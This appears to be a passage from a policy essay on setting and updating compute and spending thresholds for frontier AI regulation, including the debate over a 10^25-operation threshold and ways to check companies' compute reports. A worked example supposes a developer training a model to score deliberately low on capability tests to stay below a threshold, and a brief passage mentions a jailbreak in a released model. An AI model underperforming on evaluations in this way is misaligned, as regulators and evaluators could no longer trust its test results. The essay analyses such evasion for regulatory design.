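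This approach avoids several problems with counting compute. A company that moves work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or to computation when the model answers, is still spending money on research. Officials don't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, since the company can report at regular intervals and before any major step. This may matter more in future. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even thresholds designed to move over time may work poorly if developers keep adjusting a model after release. Duties on the company can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together.

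A spending test also avoids giving companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. They have that reason if extra duties apply only once they discover one, but their research budgets stay the same whether they look or not.

A developer that spends $1.5 billion could try to avoid the test by dividing the work among three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, as with the common-control tests in banking law, and that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few leading developers. New York's amended law counts the revenue of affiliates to prevent this kind of splitting.

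A small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply is harder to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic tests of company size, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Such tests can also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Counting only AI research spending excludes that company but still misses the small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still expect the largest developers to pose distinctive risks that justify the approach.

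A mixed version would apply duties to all the risky activities of any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. Under this rule, Anthropic could not leave its smaller Claude models out of its reports if it had trained one model above the threshold. The rule would still not cover a company that never crossed the threshold.

### Clauses for equivalent products

An equivalence clause extends a rule to products that do the same thing in a different way. American drug law has had one since 1986, when Congress passed the Federal Analogue Act to stop chemists from slightly altering a banned drug and selling the result legally. The act covers substances meant for human consumption that are "substantially similar" to certain banned drugs. Experts can disagree about what is similar enough, and in 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the act too vague to apply to one drug.

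New York's original RAISE Act had a narrow clause of this kind for distilled models. It required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher's, but did not specify which tests would show this. It also required the teacher to exceed the 10^26 threshold, so a developer could arguably avoid the clause by distilling a frontier model once and then using the result to teach another model. The clause did not cover models that became just as capable through better data. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause.

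A broader clause could cover any model that matches a covered model on an agreed set of tests, however the developer built it. This would catch efficient models as well as distilled ones. But it would depend on tests that saturate and contain mistakes, so the law would have to specify how close a match must be and who would repeat the tests.

### Expiry dates

A threshold with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew it, so they have to reconsider the number. Without an expiry date, a statute can keep a measure in force even after the president has called for its end, as happened with the supercomputer controls in 2001.

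Lawmakers may miss the expiry date, however. The Export Administration Act, the main American law on exports of civilian goods with military uses, expired in August 2001. Presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. The expiry date neither ended the rules nor produced a timely review. Without those powers, the controls would have disappeared because Congress was busy or divided.

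A law can reduce this risk by setting a default that takes effect when a threshold expires. For example, a threshold of 10^25 operations might fall to 3 × 10^24 after two years unless lawmakers chose another value. Companies that disliked the lower number would then have a reason to press for a review, rather than to delay one as they would if the threshold lapsed.

### Which devices help with drift and which with avoidance

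Some of these devices mainly help when technology changes for its own reasons, while others make a threshold harder to avoid on purpose.

| Device | Innocent drift | Deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Graded duties | Makes each error smaller | Leaves less to gain at each threshold |
| Presumption and designation | Corrects individual cases | Lets officials reach a model built to stay just below |
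| Measures joined by "or" | Helps if the measures do not all drift together | Forces a company to stay below every one |
| Falling threshold | Corrects drift directly, if the rate is right | Gives companies a new number to stay below |
| Relative threshold | Keeps the number of models steady | Does little, and a leader may influence it |
| Safety margin | Covers drift until the next review | Moves bunching to a lower value |
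| Test on the company | Is unaffected by more efficient training until small companies catch up | Works if affiliates count |
| Equivalence clause | Catches efficient models if it is broad | Closes uncounted routes |
| Expiry date | Prompts a review | Does little, and companies may wait for it |

A regulator who expects both problems needs devices from both groups. The simplest pair is probably a threshold that falls on a schedule and a designation power, which officials can use to correct the cases where the schedule turns out to be wrong.

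### One efficient model under two rules

A year after lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 operations, a hypothetical developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24. Efficiency has tripled over that year, so the model is as strong as one that would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 operations at the start of it. The developer spends $400 million a year on AI research. Under the fixed threshold, the model is 40% below the limit and the developer has no extra duties, although the model's effective compute is nearly twice the level that lawmakers meant to catch.

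A combined rule might require a short notice above 10^24 operations and safety tests for any model that meets at least one of three further conditions. The table applies this rule to the same model.

| Check | Limit after one year | The model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10^24 operations | 6 × 10^24 | Developer files a notice |
| Falling compute threshold | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | 6 × 10^24 | Tests required |
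| Capability score | Score of a 10^25 model in the first year | Higher | Tests required |
| Company's AI research | $1 billion a year | $400 million | Not met |

If lawmakers had expected efficiency to grow only 1.5-fold, the compute threshold would be 6.7 × 10^24 operations and the model would fall below it, but the model would still be covered because of its test score. If the developer had also trained the model to do badly on the tests, the regulator would at least have a notice and could investigate. A similar model trained with 9 × 10^23 operations, and deliberately made to score low, would escape every check unless somebody reported it.

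The combined rule should also do better across many models. Suppose developers train 10 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones in a year. Compute and scores each miss 30% of the dangerous models, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Each also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models, independently of the other. Officials find half of the dangerous models that both measures miss, and companies rebut half of the false alarms. Drift then doubles the miss rate for compute to 60%, but the rate for scores stays at 30%. The comparison leaves out the company test and assumes the fixed threshold allows neither rebuttal nor designation.

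| Expected number of models | Fixed compute threshold | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed before drift | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Dangerous models missed after drift | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Harmless models caught at first | 9 | 17 |
| Harmless models still caught after rebuttal | 9 | 9 |

The same drift adds three missed models under the fixed threshold and about half a model under the combined rule. But the combined rule also requires at least a first look at nearly twice as many harmless models, and its result depends on officials using their power to designate. If they didn't, the combined rule would miss about two dangerous models before drift and three afterwards, still half as many as the fixed threshold misses after drift.

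### Objections to combined rules

A company may not be able to tell in advance whether a combined rule covers its model, especially if the rule depends on rivals' training runs or an official's judgment. In the United States, the rule may also be vulnerable in court. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and that under the major questions doctrine they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Both are reasons to put the measures, the formula for any change and the limits on designation into the statute. A law can also give a company several months to comply after a designation, so that an unexpected decision does not make past conduct illegal.

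Combined rules reach more small developers, who have fewer lawyers. New York exempts accredited colleges doing academic research, but an exemption by type of institution would also cover a dangerous academic model. Requiring only a brief notice at first seems better. If 200 developers each spend two days on a notice, the total is less than two person-years. The more demanding duties can wait until a test result or an official's finding justifies them.

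Adding exemptions or conditions joined by "and" to a rule creates loopholes, because a company can escape by qualifying for one exemption or failing one condition. Adding a condition joined by "or" makes the rule harder to escape, because the company has one more threshold to stay below. Lawmakers can therefore add triggers of this kind fairly safely, but should be suspicious of every exception. Complexity still favours large companies, which can afford to hire people to study the rule, so a trigger that rarely catches anything the others miss is not worth having.

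Officials with discretion may also yield to pressure from politicians or companies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, describes the Trump administration as regularly holding back new frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A developer that does not know the criteria cannot prepare for a decision or show that it was wrong. The opposite danger is that industry will capture the regulator. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses this danger for a proposed self-regulatory body for AI, and argues that careful design of the body's governance and of the agency supervising it can help.

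The law could list the permitted grounds for designation, set a deadline, and require officials to publish their reasons and allow an appeal. These requirements would make it harder to single out a company unfairly, but officials could still favour a company by not designating its model. The EU partly addresses this by letting its scientific panel alert officials to models they have overlooked. A law could go further by requiring officials to publish a response to each alert.

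## Who updates a threshold, and how quickly

If efficiency triples every year, a threshold that was right for 2026 but took legislators until 2029 to enact would be 27 times too high. Avoiding this requires someone with the authority to change the threshold, a timetable for reviewing it, and reliable facts about the models near it.

The delay matters as well as the interval between revisions. Write d for the time between gathering the evidence and the new number taking effect, and T for the time between one revision and the next, with g again the yearly growth in efficiency. If each revision sets the number that was right when officials gathered their evidence, the threshold is too high by a factor of

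g^d just after a revision, and g^(d + T) just before the next.

The 27-fold figure assumes a g of 3. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency increases only 4.8-fold over a three-year wait. The foundation supports California's law but still expects legislators to have to update its threshold repeatedly.

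### Three procedures

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in a law. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the member states' governments three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. With three months of preparation and no extension, a change could take effect in about half a year. But Article 51(3) sets no date for a review, and the Commission has not changed the threshold since the Act took effect more than two years ago. It may not be obvious whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise it to 10^26, but gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it.

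California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. No official can make those changes, so the legislature would have to pass a bill. Moses notes that California's bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that a faster change usually needs a two-thirds vote, an executive order or another special route. A threshold recommended at the first deadline would therefore normally apply from January 2028, more than two years after legislators chose 10^26. With a g of 3, that delay corresponds to about a twelvefold change.

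Californian legislators have twice considered a faster procedure. *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, with a board's approval. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists the removal of that power among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents, along with raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The yearly report replaced that power. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected the report to deal with "scope creep" as more models crossed 10^26, but a year later the more urgent problem was strong models that stayed below that threshold.

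An ordinary act can take effect quickly when the politics are favourable. State senator Scott Wiener announced SB 53's transparency rules on 9 July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*), and they were in force less than six months later. Congress has been slower. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, and in July a group of members introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

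The table compares three timetables. The delays are rough assumptions, and each row shows what would happen if the owner acted at every opportunity, which neither the Commission nor California has yet done.

| Procedure | Delay | Interval | How far too high, if g is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission amends the number every year | 6 months | 1 year | 1.7 to 5.2 times |
| California legislates after every yearly report | 1 year | 1 year | 3 to 9 times |
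| A legislature returns to the subject every three years | 1 year | 3 years | 3 to 81 times |

Letting an agency update a threshold does not guarantee that updates will be quick. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

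### The dispute over 10^25 in American law

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies that were less likely to develop powerful models. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations written mainly for the federal government. The framework would cover only developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic based these figures on its understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It expected that the compute needed might fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense. Under the framework, an agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

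The proposal drew wider attention in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but said that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 for leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that established companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

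Sacks's comparison with leading models looks weak, because four days later Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the 10^25 threshold. Some companies' largest models may well have taken 10^27, but that would not settle where the threshold belongs. Lawmakers who want to catch dangerous models need to know the smallest amount of compute that can produce one, and they can learn little about that from the size of the largest run.

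Sacks has a stronger point about start-ups if compute is the only test. At the chip speed Meta reported and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. The EU's threshold already covers such companies. But a start-up that earned $50 million and spent $100 million on research would have no obligations under Anthropic's June framework, however large its model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calling the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". If the bill keeps the framework's size test, it would not cover small start-ups today.

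Sacks did write "eventually", though. The framework adjusts the $500 million figure only for inflation, so more companies will pass it as the AI business grows, and training a model above 10^25 operations will keep getting cheaper. The framework also leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the operations used to train it. Lawmakers would have to choose between two errors. Counting those operations could make a successful software company a "frontier" developer for adapting a large free model, while excluding them could let a company apply heavy reinforcement learning to the same model and stay below the threshold.

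The cost would also fall unevenly among the companies covered. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic would pay too, since the lower threshold covers more Claude models. But it would probably pay less than a rival of the same size because it already publishes much of what the framework would require, so its willingness to accept the rule is weak evidence that compliance is cheap.

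Leaving the threshold at 10^26 could also lead to people being harmed by a strong model that nobody had to test. On the known facts, 10^25 with a size test seems better supported than 10^26. The spending condition would also cover well-funded companies with almost no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. But the size test would exempt a small developer with a dangerous model, and every concession to Sacks's argument makes that exemption larger. If California replaced 10^26 with 10^25 without adding a size test, small developers would be covered, because SB 53's lighter duties apply regardless of revenue.

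### Checking the companies' figures

Anthropic knew how much compute its own models had used when it proposed a threshold of 10^25 in June. Sacks, legislators and everyone else had to rely on estimates until December. To revise a threshold well, its owner needs those figures earlier and a way to check them.

The easiest check is to compare the two estimates of compute, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips' running time. This should catch careless omissions, but a company determined to mislead could falsify both figures, since it supplies both.

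A cloud provider's records come from somebody else. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold, and its provider billed it for 12 million hours on H100 chips. If the chips reached 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they performed

(12 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

operations, nearly twice the reported figure. For the developer's report to cover everything the chips did, they would have had to run at only 21% of their top speed. There could be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or answering customers' questions, because the bill does not reveal what the chips were doing. The official would at least know to ask for the training logs. This check is not available for a company that trains in its own data centres, and one that rents from several providers can be checked only by someone who has all the bills.

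European officials can now demand such records. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and fine a company for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Reports that companies must submit unprompted are less dependable. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, possibly because the scope of the duty is unclear. A duty to report compute has the same weakness if each company decides which operations count.

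Outside assessors have recently begun to work inside two leading companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot block what they publish. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

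An assessor who could read the training logs could answer most of the questions that a cloud bill leaves open, but the public might not learn the answers. Anthropic's June framework would forbid independent evaluators to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size, and anyone who knew the cost could estimate the compute. A law could get round this by having the assessor tell the regulator only whether a model is above or below the threshold. That would reveal very little to competitors and would be enough for the regulator to apply the rule. To revise the rule, the regulator would need the actual compute totals, in confidence.

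The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the assessors' independence. Examiners work for the government and a bank cannot end their visit, whereas the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to have them. California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but Moses notes that neither requires a developer to submit to an audit, and that the state's compulsory register of auditors starts only in 2029. The governor's November recommendations would make continuing outside oversight mandatory.

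Who chooses the evaluator matters too. In its framework, Anthropic suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The draft bill dropped this kind of control and let evaluators certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted there, expects auditors under such a law to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

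### Changes made for convenience

An owner who can change a threshold quickly can also change it for bad reasons. American officials kept raising the supercomputer limit to suit what manufacturers were about to sell. Anthropic, which owns its capability triggers, narrowed a security requirement just before releasing Claude Opus 4 and reworded its higher biology threshold just before releasing Mythos 5. Each change had a respectable argument behind it, so requiring an argument for every change would not have stopped them.

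Companies worry more about officials who act against them. In June 2026 Anthropic's newest models went offline after the federal government objected to a "jailbreak" (a way around the safeguards) in Claude Fable 5. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

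That experience may explain why the draft bill gave officials so little room. Hashim reports that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a court before blocking a model, and could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Because the bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Hashim calls this rigidity indefensible, given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to advance. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised a revision after the criticism. The June framework had been more flexible, with a yearly review and possible agency rules, subject to court review.

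Drift steadily loosens a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger, so a procedure that makes every change equally hard favours loosening. Lawmakers could compensate by making the threshold easier to lower than to raise, since missing a dangerous model is a harder mistake to correct than covering a harmless one. For example, an agency might be free to lower the threshold by up to a factor of three a year after three months of public comment, while only the legislature could raise it. The legislature could also set a floor, say 10^24 operations, to protect universities and small companies from an overzealous agency.

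This arrangement would suit the EU less well if it aims to single out the most advanced models of the day, because the agency would need to be able to raise the threshold easily as more companies crossed it. Lawmakers have to choose between the two aims before deciding whether raising or lowering the threshold should be harder.

The owner should have to publish its reasons for moving a threshold in either direction, including the evidence and the rate of drift it assumed. When President Clinton raised the supercomputer limit in August 2000, his report to Congress left out more than half of the military applications affected. The requirement to give reasons did not prevent the change, but it let Congress's auditors find the omission.

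A yearly review of errors would provide similar evidence about the threshold itself. The reviewer, preferably an auditor who did not set the threshold, would list strong models that fell below it and weak ones that crossed it. An American list for 2026 would include Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. A European list would include any models above 10^25 operations that are no better than GPT-4. California's Department of Technology could include a first list in its report due by 1 January, but it would have to ask Anthropic how many operations each model used.
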